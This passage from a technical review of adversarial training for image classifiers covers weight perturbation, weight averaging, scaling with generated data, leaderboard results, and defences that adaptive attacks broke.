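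The original MART ablations used only 20-step PGD, so they can't show which part of the loss causes the gap. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) found a similar weakness in GAIR, another method that weights training images unequally. GAIR's accuracy dropped markedly under AutoAttack, and the paper suggested masked gradients as a possible cause. On these figures, MART is less robust than the base procedure and needs more computation, about as much as TRADES.

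### A second attack, on the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is meant to reduce robust overfitting. Wu, Xia and Wang trained a ResNet-18 with the base procedure for 200 epochs. By the end, it correctly classified 84% of the training images under PGD attack but only 43% of the test images.

They then measured how fast the adversarial loss rises when the weights move in a random direction. Until about epoch 103, when test robustness peaked, this rise was slow. It then became steeper as training continued, and the gap between training and test robustness widened. At the end of training, networks trained with TRADES, MART or early stopping had a flatter loss and a smaller gap than networks trained with the base procedure.

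AWP makes flatness part of the objective by adding a second maximization to the min-max formula:

min over w of max over v of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(w + v, x + δ, y) ]

The weights are now written w, and v is a perturbation of them. While δ is chosen separately for each image, one v applies to the whole batch. In each layer, the size of v is limited to a fraction γ of the size of the weights, and γ was 0.5% for the WideResNet. A relative limit makes sense because the scale of a layer is partly arbitrary. With the usual ReLU activation, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged.

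For each batch, the trainer first runs ten steps of PGD to make the adversarial images x′. The trainer then moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on those images:

v = Π( η · ‖w‖ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖ )

Here η is the step size, and Π shrinks v if it exceeds the limit. Finally, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights w + v but applies the update to the original weights:

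w ← w − (learning rate) · ∇L(w + v, x′, y)

Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.1, which rises to 0.9 under the worst small shift in the weights, and another has a loss of 0.2, which rises only to 0.3. The base procedure favors the first setting, while AWP favors the second. If the loss on test images, as a function of the weights, is a slightly shifted version of the loss on training images, the second setting is also safer on test images.

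The extra step needs one more gradient per batch, and Wu, Xia and Wang measured about 8% more training time. Taking five or ten steps to find v did not help. Random perturbations did not help either, because they had to be more than a hundred times larger to flatten the loss, and at that size they made the network hard to train.

### More than a substitute for early stopping

Early stopping also avoids robust overfitting, so the fair comparison is between each method's best checkpoint. On the ResNet-18, AWP raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%. The other remedies, which Rice and colleagues had already tried, again failed to beat early stopping. Wu, Xia and Wang point out a drawback of early stopping, which is that it ends training when the network classifies only about 60% of the training images correctly under PGD. AWP lets training continue longer before the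 network overfits.

On CIFAR-100, the base procedure's accuracy under PGD fell from a peak of 27.22% to 20.82% at the end of training. With AWP, it fell only from 30.71% to 30.28%. On SVHN, AWP reduced the fall from 8.9 points to 3.3.

On WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose 1.4 points, from 52.60% with the base procedure to 54.04%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points. Standard deviations over five runs were below 0.4 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gain.

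A flatter loss does not always mean higher robustness, however. The early-stopped network had the flattest loss of those compared, but not the highest test robustness. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight perturbations improved the best robust accuracy somewhat and large ones reduced it, probably because the network then uses capacity to resist changes to its weights. The paper attributes most of AWP's benefit to suppressing robust overfitting.

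### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, w̄, and updates it after every training step:

w̄ ← τ · w̄ + (1 − τ) · w

With τ = 0.999, the copy is roughly an average of the weights over the last 1,000 steps, or about two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Training continues on w, and the final model uses w̄ to make predictions. The method needs memory for the second copy but computes no additional gradients, so it adds almost nothing to the training time.

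Each batch pulls the weights towards a solution that suits its own images and their current perturbations. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² for a single weight, and the updates move it back and forth between 0.8 and 1.2. The loss is 0.04 at both points, but the average weight is 1, where the loss is zero. In a real network, the average tends to lie nearer the middle of a low-loss region than any single checkpoint, so a small difference between the training and test losses matters less. AWP reduces robust overfitting by steering training towards flat regions, and averaging does so in a related way, by picking a more central point in the region that training has reached.

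Averaging does not remove the cause of overfitting. If training continues long after robust accuracy has peaked, the older, better weights count for less in the average and w̄ overfits too. Methods often combine averaging with other changes, as the 2023 single-step method of Jia and colleagues did, which makes it easy to credit those changes with the effect of averaging. A fair test of such a method has to average the baseline's weights as well.

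### Do the gains add up?

Wu, Xia and Wang combined AWP with five training methods. The first three rows of the table use WideResNet-34-10, and the last two use WideResNet-28-10 and additional data. Robust self-training (RST) applies the TRADES loss to the CIFAR-10 training set and 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier has labelled.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Clean, with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with AWP |
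|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training on other data | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| RST | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

AWP seems to add twice as much to TRADES as to plain adversarial training, 3.1 points against 1.4. Part of the difference probably comes from the TRADES baseline. Its 53.08% is the same figure Croce and Hein measured for the model released by the designers of TRADES, who used a weight decay of 0.0002. Wu, Xia and Wang used 0.0005. With that value, Pang and colleagues got 53.83% from TRADES alone, which would reduce AWP's gain to about 2.3 points. Their best TRADES run, at the nearly identical perturbation budget of 0.031, reached 54.64%, which would reduce the gain to 1.5.

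Combining TRADES with AWP gained 3.6 points over the base procedure, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains of about 1.6 and 1.4. The combination also kept 85.36% clean accuracy, within a point of the base procedure's. When both use AWP, MART is only 0.2 points ahead of plain adversarial training.

Smaller refinements combine less well. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, label smoothing raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training under AutoAttack by 0.55 points, Softplus (a smooth activation function) raised it by 0.51, and the two together raised it by 0.82. Softplus added only 0.08 points to TRADES.

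AWP helps less when training uses extra data. Its gain was 2.5 points after pre-training but only 0.5 with RST, where clean accuracy also fell by 1.4 points. If the two RST networks disagree on 10% of the test images, 0.5 points is less than two standard errors. We would expect a smaller gain if AWP works mainly by reducing overfitting, because more training images also reduce overfitting. MART, also tested with 500,000 extra images, had a reported accuracy of 65.04% under PGD, against 63.10% for RST. Given MART's results under AutoAttack, that lead is weak evidence of greater robustness.

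### Later divergence losses

Several newer losses decompose the Kullback-Leibler divergence in TRADES. In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) proved that, for gradient-based training, this divergence is equivalent to the sum of a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels.

One can see this from the gradients. Let a be the clean image's logits and b the adversarial image's. The gradient of KL( p ‖ q ) with respect to b is q − p, the same as for a cross-entropy that uses the clean probabilities p as its target. The gradient with respect to a is the same as for

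¼ · Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ · [ (aᵢ − aⱼ) − (bᵢ − bⱼ) ]²

with the weights pᵢpⱼ held fixed. TRADES therefore contains a form of logit pairing. It compares gaps between logits instead of the logits themselves, and it gives the most weight to pairs of classes that the network considers likely.

The gradient of the squared error passes only through the clean logits, so this term has no effect when those logits come from a fixed teacher network, as in knowledge distillation. Cui and colleagues changed the loss so that the squared error always has an effect, and added information about each class as a whole to reduce the influence of unusual images. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a follow-up, uses smoother weights to help training converge when the teacher is very confident. *D2R* (2025) also combines a divergence with a squared error, and uses a second network to guide the one being trained.

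Gonçalves and colleagues list other changes to the loss, including one that compares the gradients of clean and adversarial images and one that replaces hard labels with the network's own soft predictions to reduce robust overfitting. For their own experiments in June 2026, they still chose plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART as the representative methods.

### Distances instead of a final linear layer

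In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) used the improved loss of Cui and colleagues to fine-tune a new final layer on networks that others had trained adversarially. A standard final layer computes each logit as the inner product of the image's features z with a weight vector wᵢ. Wang's layer assigns the image to the class whose prototype, a typical feature vector, is nearest to z.

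The argument for using distances instead of inner products is that a small perturbation changes distances by a smaller percentage. In a space with many dimensions, an image's features are almost at right angles to the weight vectors of most classes, so those inner products are close to zero and even a small change is large relative to them. Distances are rarely close to zero.

But an attack succeeds by changing which class scores highest, and percentage changes in single scores don't determine that. Expanding the squared distance gives

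−‖z − wᵢ‖² = 2 z·wᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖z‖².

The last term is the same for every class, so with fixed prototypes, choosing the nearest one gives the same class as a linear layer with weights 2wᵢ and biases −‖wᵢ‖². Any real gain must therefore come from the choice of prototypes. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers only individual logits and leaves open the effect on the predicted class.

The full method mixes two sets of prototypes, one averaged over the training data and one computed from the batch of images the network is classifying. It raised the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models by 1.6 to 5.6 points. The strongest model's robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

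The test was weaker than standard AutoAttack. It left out FAB, ran 40 attack steps instead of 100, and used a quarter of the test images. With 2,500 images and two models that disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the gap between the models is 0.6 points. The gain of 2.3 points is therefore probably not sampling error, but the smallest gains on CIFAR-100 could be.

A more serious problem is that the new layer obstructs gradients, as Wang recognised. Wang therefore ran the gradient-based attacks on two substitutes, the original final layer and a smoothed version of the new one, and tested the resulting images on the complete model. Square Attack ran directly on it, but that attack is usually weaker than a good white-box attack. The original networks were attacked directly, so some of the reported gain may reflect a less effective attack on the new model. Predictions also depend on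 the other images in the batch, which the usual definition of robust accuracy does not allow for.

### Adversarial examples remain in every method

TRADES runs PGD on every batch to compute its penalty, although it has no classification loss on adversarial images. MART and AWP run the same kind of attack. Weight averaging only averages the weights that training produces. Wang's final layer learned from ten-step adversarial examples on top of networks that were already robust.

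Zhang and colleagues tested an older method that, like TRADES, penalises differences between the network's outputs on two versions of an image. The older method makes the second version with random noise instead of an attack, so comparing it with TRADES shows how much the attack contributes. The network trained with noise had 94.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.15% under 20-step PGD. A network trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, also without adversarial examples, had 95.34% and 0%.

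## More data and larger models, 2019 to 2026

Changes to the loss and the weights add between one and four points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best result under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 rose by much more than that from 2020 to 2024. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, trained with the base procedure, scored 53.42%, and the current record is 73.71%. Most of the rise came from more training images, larger networks and more computation.

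### Why robustness takes more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied a simple problem with two classes, where each example is its class's average plus random noise. They proved that one example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but that with any training method, the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

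Suppose each input has 10,000 values, the average of every value is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner has no access to the averages, so it uses its single training example as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but on a clean input the errors in the 10,000 weights largely cancel, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

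An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 prevents this cancellation. The attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, so every noisy weight adds to the damage, and accuracy falls to nearly 0%. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks to a fifth, and the classifier is almost always right even under attack.

Photographs are far more complicated, but a shortage of data would also explain robust overfitting. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* describes this explanation as widely believed but notes that the cause is still debated.

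### From borrowed photographs to generated ones

Carmon and colleagues introduced robust self-training in 2019. It reached 59.53% with 500,000 extra photographs and a WideResNet-28-10, a network 28 layers deep and ten times the standard width. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the larger WideResNet-70-16 and got 65.87% with extra photographs and 57.14% without them, a difference of 8.7 points.

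Generated images can be used when suitable photographs are not available. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues and a second team led by Gowal used images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* repeated this in 2023 with a newer generator, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues took the approach further in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The table combines their figures with those Croce and colleagues list in *RobustBench*.

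| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 500,000 photographs (2019) | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Outside photographs (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
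| 50 million from a newer generator (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million from three generators (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

### Separating data, size and training time

The 2023 experiments come closest to isolating the effect of data. Every run used TRADES, weight averaging and ten-step PGD. Each epoch used 50,000 images, no matter how many the generator had produced, so adding data did not lengthen training. The figures below are for a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs.

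| Generated images | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million images add 9.0 points at the best checkpoint, and the next 49 million add only 1.2. Five repeated runs with a million images had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so random variation cannot explain the 9.0-point gain. Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 images.

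More data makes longer training worthwhile. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it from 54.57% to 53.13%.

The quality of the generated images matters too. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. A million images with an FID of 35.5 gave 57.78% robust accuracy, and a million with an FID of 1.8 gave 63.35%. With the same number of images, epochs and batch size, robust accuracy was 3.2 points higher with the newer generator than in the 2021 work (63.96% against 60.73%). The earlier run also used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. CutMix lowered accuracy by about half a point in the 2023 tests, so the generator may not account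 for the whole difference.

The published runs also give a path from the small network without generated images to the 2023 record:

| Cumulative change | Under AutoAttack | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, no generated images | 54.37% | |
| Add 1 million generated images | 63.35% | 9.0 |
| Switch to WideResNet-70-16 | 65.54% | 2.2 |
| 5 million images, 800 epochs | 67.92% | 2.4 |
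| 50 million images, 2,000 epochs, larger batches | 70.69% | 2.8 |

How the 16.3-point gain divides among the changes depends on their order, and the last two rows each combine several changes. Still, data accounts for more than half of the gain. Enlarging the network from 36 million to 267 million parameters adds only 2.2 points.

The final run of 2,000 epochs takes about two weeks on eight A100 graphics processors, at 9.93 minutes per epoch. Generating 50 million images takes another four and a half days on four A100s.

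Every run in these experiments used both TRADES and weight averaging, so the experiments do not show how much either contributes. Robust accuracy stayed between 62.32% and 63.35% as the weight β of the TRADES penalty varied from 2 to 8. Label smoothing added 0.5 points. The effect of batch size is unclear, since the paper gives 64.05% in one table and 65.21% in another for what appear to be identical settings.

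Some refinements stop helping once data is plentiful. IDBH, a data augmentation method designed for adversarial training, had outperformed its rivals without extra data. With a million generated images, it scored 63.24%, while ordinary cropping and flipping scored 63.35%. Adversarial weight perturbation had also helped little when training used extra photographs.

On Tiny ImageNet, the gain from training on generated images depended heavily on the generator's own training data. Images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while images from one trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30% in the same number of epochs. The second generator had learned from many more photographs, so its images gave the classifier indirect access to outside data.

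The internal features of diffusion models may also be useful. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to align its own features with them, and reports consistent improvements to adversarial training across several datasets.

### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more of the same would go. They trained WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using nearly the same procedure as the 2023 work. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For images of perfect quality, it is

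L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. For imperfect images, B and E also depend on the FID.

The fit implies that a developer with more computation should increase N and D at about the same rate. With four times the computation, the developer would use roughly twice the parameters and twice the images. If the images are poor, more of the computation should go to enlarging the network, because additional images help less.

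By this rule, the network behind the 2023 record was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as that network, reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation. This is 0.9 points above the 2023 record, about twice the gain from many refinements. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7%.

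The 73.71% model processed 500 million training samples, including some repeats, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The 2023 record-holder took about 2 × 10²⁰ by Bartoldson and colleagues' formula. Three more points of robust accuracy therefore took at least five times as much computation.

Returns diminish quickly after that. The fitted laws predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Approaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors.

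The researchers suspected that some attacked images no longer show the object named by their label. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and the researchers judged 727 of these images invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. If people would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

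The close match is suggestive, but three people from the research team are a small sample, and AutoAttack made the images to fool this particular network. The extrapolation also extends about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. More importantly for refinements, the formula describes WideResNets trained with one procedure. A better loss or architecture could change its constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues argue that further progress depends on more efficient algorithms and architectures.

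### ImageNet

Extra images have contributed less to progress on ImageNet at the usual perturbation budget of 4/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard, 29 of which use no additional training data.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced older networks with vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with self-attention, and with ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. They also replaced the first layer of each network with a short stack of convolutions. According to Croce and colleagues, the smallest ConvNeXt reaches 49.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a 2020 ResNet-50 of similar size reaches 34.96%. The largest ConvNeXt adds another 8.2 points.

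Architecture does not explain the whole improvement, because Singh and colleagues also started from networks pre-trained on clean images and used heavier data augmentation. Two leaderboard entries use the same transformer, Swin-B, with different training procedures, and robust accuracy is 38.30% for the 2022 entry and 56.16% for the 2023 entry. The leaderboard does not show how much of that 18-point gap comes from pre-training, data augmentation or longer training.

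The top ImageNet entry, MIMIR, pre-trains a Swin-L by having it reconstruct hidden parts of images. It scores 59.68%, and the runner-up, also a Swin-L, scores 59.56%. The difference is six of the leaderboard's 5,000 test images. With the smaller Swin-B, MIMIR trails the runner-up's method by 0.26 points.

### The leaderboard in 2026

When Bunzel examined the *RobustBench* leaderboard in July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024. The 73.71% network was still the highest CIFAR-10 entry in the leaderboard's own table. It uses TRADES, weight averaging, label smoothing and a smooth activation function, all refinements that existed by 2019. Nobody has published a plain adversarial training run with comparable data and computation, so it is unknown how much of the network's robust accuracy depends on these refinements.

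Other entries near the top allow rough comparisons. According to the notes on RobustBench, a modified WideResNet trained with 50 million generated images scores 71.07%, 0.4 points above the standard WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with the loss of Cui and colleagues, which is related to TRADES, scores 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for the same network trained with TRADES. Both leads are less than half a point, and the training settings may not match exactly.

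A leading leaderboard entry can overstate a gain, as MeanSparse illustrates. This module, added after training, suppresses small deviations of a network's features from their average. Bunzel names MeanSparse models as the most robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the leaderboard's table lists lower figures.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, Bunzel | With MeanSparse, leaderboard table |
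|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The figures probably differ because Bunzel's come from AutoAttack and the lower ones come from a stronger attack. Croce and colleagues accept results from outside evaluators and rank each model by its lowest known robust accuracy. On those figures, the module slightly reduces robustness on all three datasets.

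### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks still make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Bunzel compared leaderboard models with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The average gap in accuracy on these images was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Bunzel's averages are less reliable when they also include approximate architecture matches. For one CIFAR-100 model with 75.13% clean accuracy, *VanillaBench* reports a gap of 20.21 points. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, the figure it uses for a similar network on the easier CIFAR-10 dataset.

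Extra data improves both robustness and clean accuracy, whereas TRADES gives up some clean accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, a million generated images raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 84.6% to 91.1%. Longer training with more images raised it to 92.4%, 3.6 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for ordinary training. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, while the ten most robust networks average 93.65%, a wider gap of nearly 6 points.

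### Other kinds of perturbation

All the robust accuracies so far in this section are for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. An attack could instead limit the total change to the image (the ℓ₁ norm), which allows large changes to a few pixels. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model that resists small changes spread across the whole image may be much weaker against changes concentrated in a few places.

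*Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 leaderboard models, including the 2023 network that scored 70.69%, against several kinds of perturbation. Robust accuracy averaged over these kinds was 12.3 points lower than accuracy against per-pixel perturbations alone. Under the worst kind for each model, it was 23.5 points lower. ℓ₁ attacks consistently reduced accuracy the most.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because a gap between norms depends on the budget chosen for each, and there is no natural way to equate them. The paper also contains errors. Its abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but its results section gives that gap as 11.2 points. The paper lists one model at 71.07%, whereas the leaderboard gives 63.35%.

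Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy when images are accidentally damaged. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 pictures, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, a WideResNet-70-16 trained against per-pixel attacks with extra data averaged 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network.

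## Training without adversarial examples, 2018 to 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and most of them were used to attack the training images. A method that got similar robustness from unaltered images would need far less computation. Researchers have proposed using several of the refinements on their own, without adversarial training, and have also proposed methods that never used it. Networks trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing kept almost no accuracy under strong attacks, and ME-Net kept at most 15%.

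### Label smoothing

Label smoothing adds no computation, which made early reports that it improved robustness attractive. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that label smoothing improved clean accuracy and resistance to attacks such as FGSM and C&W on several small datasets.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested an extreme version of label smoothing on a WideResNet-34-10. For a picture of a cat, the target was 19% for "cat" and 9% for each of the other nine classes. The loss is lowest when the network outputs these probabilities, which requires the "cat" logit to exceed the others by ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75. Without smoothing, widening that gap always lowers the loss. The logits ranged from about −5 to 15 in the ordinary network and from −0.08 to 0.7 in the smoothed one.

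| Attack on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 deliberately varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD images made on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

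The network trained with label smoothing looks far more robust than the adversarially trained one under ordinary PGD, but two results in the table cast doubt on this. Its accuracy rose when the attack took more, smaller steps, and adversarial images made on a different network lowered its accuracy more than PGD with full access did. Label smoothing had made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find but had not removed them.

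Summers and Dinneen got a very different result for transferred images. Their smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy on images made to fool an ordinary network. But their attack was weaker, since a second ordinary network still classified 26.8% of the same images correctly. Fu and colleagues suggest label smoothing as a quick way to get a low level of defence, but their own transfer result is a good reason not to rely on it.

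Adding random noise to the training images makes label smoothing and logit squeezing look stronger. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* explains this with a linear approximation, in which an attacker who wants the network to choose a wrong class w over the correct class y needs a budget of at least

(z_y − z_w) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_w‖₁.

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator measures how quickly a perturbation can close it. Adversarial training shrinks both, but the denominator more. Label smoothing alone shrinks the gap too much to help, and networks trained this way scored 0.00% under PGD on MNIST. Adding noise to label smoothing makes the denominator shrink faster than the gap.

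On CIFAR-10, a network trained with squeezing and noise kept 52.30% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.84% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 40.94%, below that of the adversarially trained network. Even 40.94% probably overstates its robustness, because Mosbach and colleagues removed almost all of squeezing's apparent robustness by using many restarts, though at twice the budget.

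### Defences that adaptive attacks broke

Five of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 changed how a CIFAR-10 classifier learns or what it is built from, without needing adversarial examples. The original and retested accuracies for four of them follow. Budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.031.

| Defence | Budget | Claimed | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
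| k-Winners-Take-All | 0.031 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | 0.1 claimed, 0.031 retested | 13.5% | 1.5% |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer (here a tenth of them), so a tiny change to the image can alter which ones survive, and the loss jumps between small plateaus. PGD follows the gradient, which describes only the current plateau and not the jumps. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near the image at each step. Their attack also defeated the adversarially trained version, so the activation function had destroyed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

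The error-correcting defence trains many networks, each on a different yes-or-no question about the class, and compares their combined answers with a codeword for each class. Its original evaluation reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is impossible because an attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then do better than chance on ten equally common classes. The error arose because a redundant chain of exponentials and logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the chain and using a better loss brought accuracy below 20%, and repeated targeted attacks brought it below 5%.

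Ensemble diversity trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes, in the hope that no single perturbation will fool them all. Tripling PGD's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10%. Restarts and a second attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, reduced it to zero. EMPIR takes a majority vote among networks that store numbers at different levels of precision. When retested, it was less accurate than claimed, even though the attacker had less than a third of the original budget.

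The fifth defence was the new classification loss that also scored 0% under AutoAttack. It trains the network to place each class's features near a fixed centre, and an image gets the label of the centre nearest its features. Tramèr and colleagues pushed each image's features directly towards the centres of the wrong classes, which reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

### Mixup inference and its adversarially trained base

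A defence can also appear to add robustness that comes entirely from the underlying network. Mixup inference blends the input x with each of 15 other images s, computing 0.6x + 0.4s, and averages the resulting logits. Blending scales both the original image and the perturbation to 60%, so the perturbation is as large relative to the image as before. The method's designers had expected the smaller perturbation to weaken an attack.

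The strongest base network came from a form of adversarial training and had 42.5% robust accuracy on its own. Adding mixup inference raised the reported figure to 63.4% against attackers unaware of the defence and about 57% under an adaptive attack. That attack averaged the finished perturbations from several PGD runs, but averaging failed attacks seldom produces a successful one.

Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending at every step, using as many blended images as the defence does. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, leaving at most 1.4 points of the reported gain of about 14. They ran only 50 steps because the attack was slow, and thought that more repetitions would probably lower accuracy further.

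### Penalising the gradient

A smooth network is nearly linear close to an image, so an attack can raise the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained ImageNet networks on clean images to minimise

0.8 · L(θ, x, y) + 1.2 · ε · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁.

If both weights were 1, this would be the linear estimate of the loss on an FGSM image. Training doesn't require making that image, but it does require differentiating the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. This takes five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps, and each batch took 63% as long in measured time.

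The comparison of the two methods used a Swin-B transformer. Both runs started from the same kind of network, pre-trained on clean images, and used the same training recipe.

| Training on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
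| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at the usual budget. The baseline was strong, almost equal to the 56.16% listed for a Swin-B on the public leaderboard. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Earlier gradient penalties had done much worse. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a network trained with one scored 0% under PGD. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function. With the usual ReLU, a network's gradient is constant within small regions and jumps at their borders, so the penalty is hard to minimise by following gradients. They trained three versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in the activation function.

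| Activation function | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GeLU (smooth) | 60.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU (smooth) | 61.84% | 30.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU added 23 points with the gradient penalty but only 1 point with adversarial training. The penalty also needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate. Without these, training collapsed even in smooth networks.

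A network trained with a gradient penalty could have small gradients at clean images but a steep loss a short distance away, so it may only appear robust. AutoAttack is a reasonable test for this because the trained network has no random or non-differentiable parts, Auto-PGD moves away from the clean image, and Square Attack needs no gradients. Accuracy under 100 steps of PGD also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

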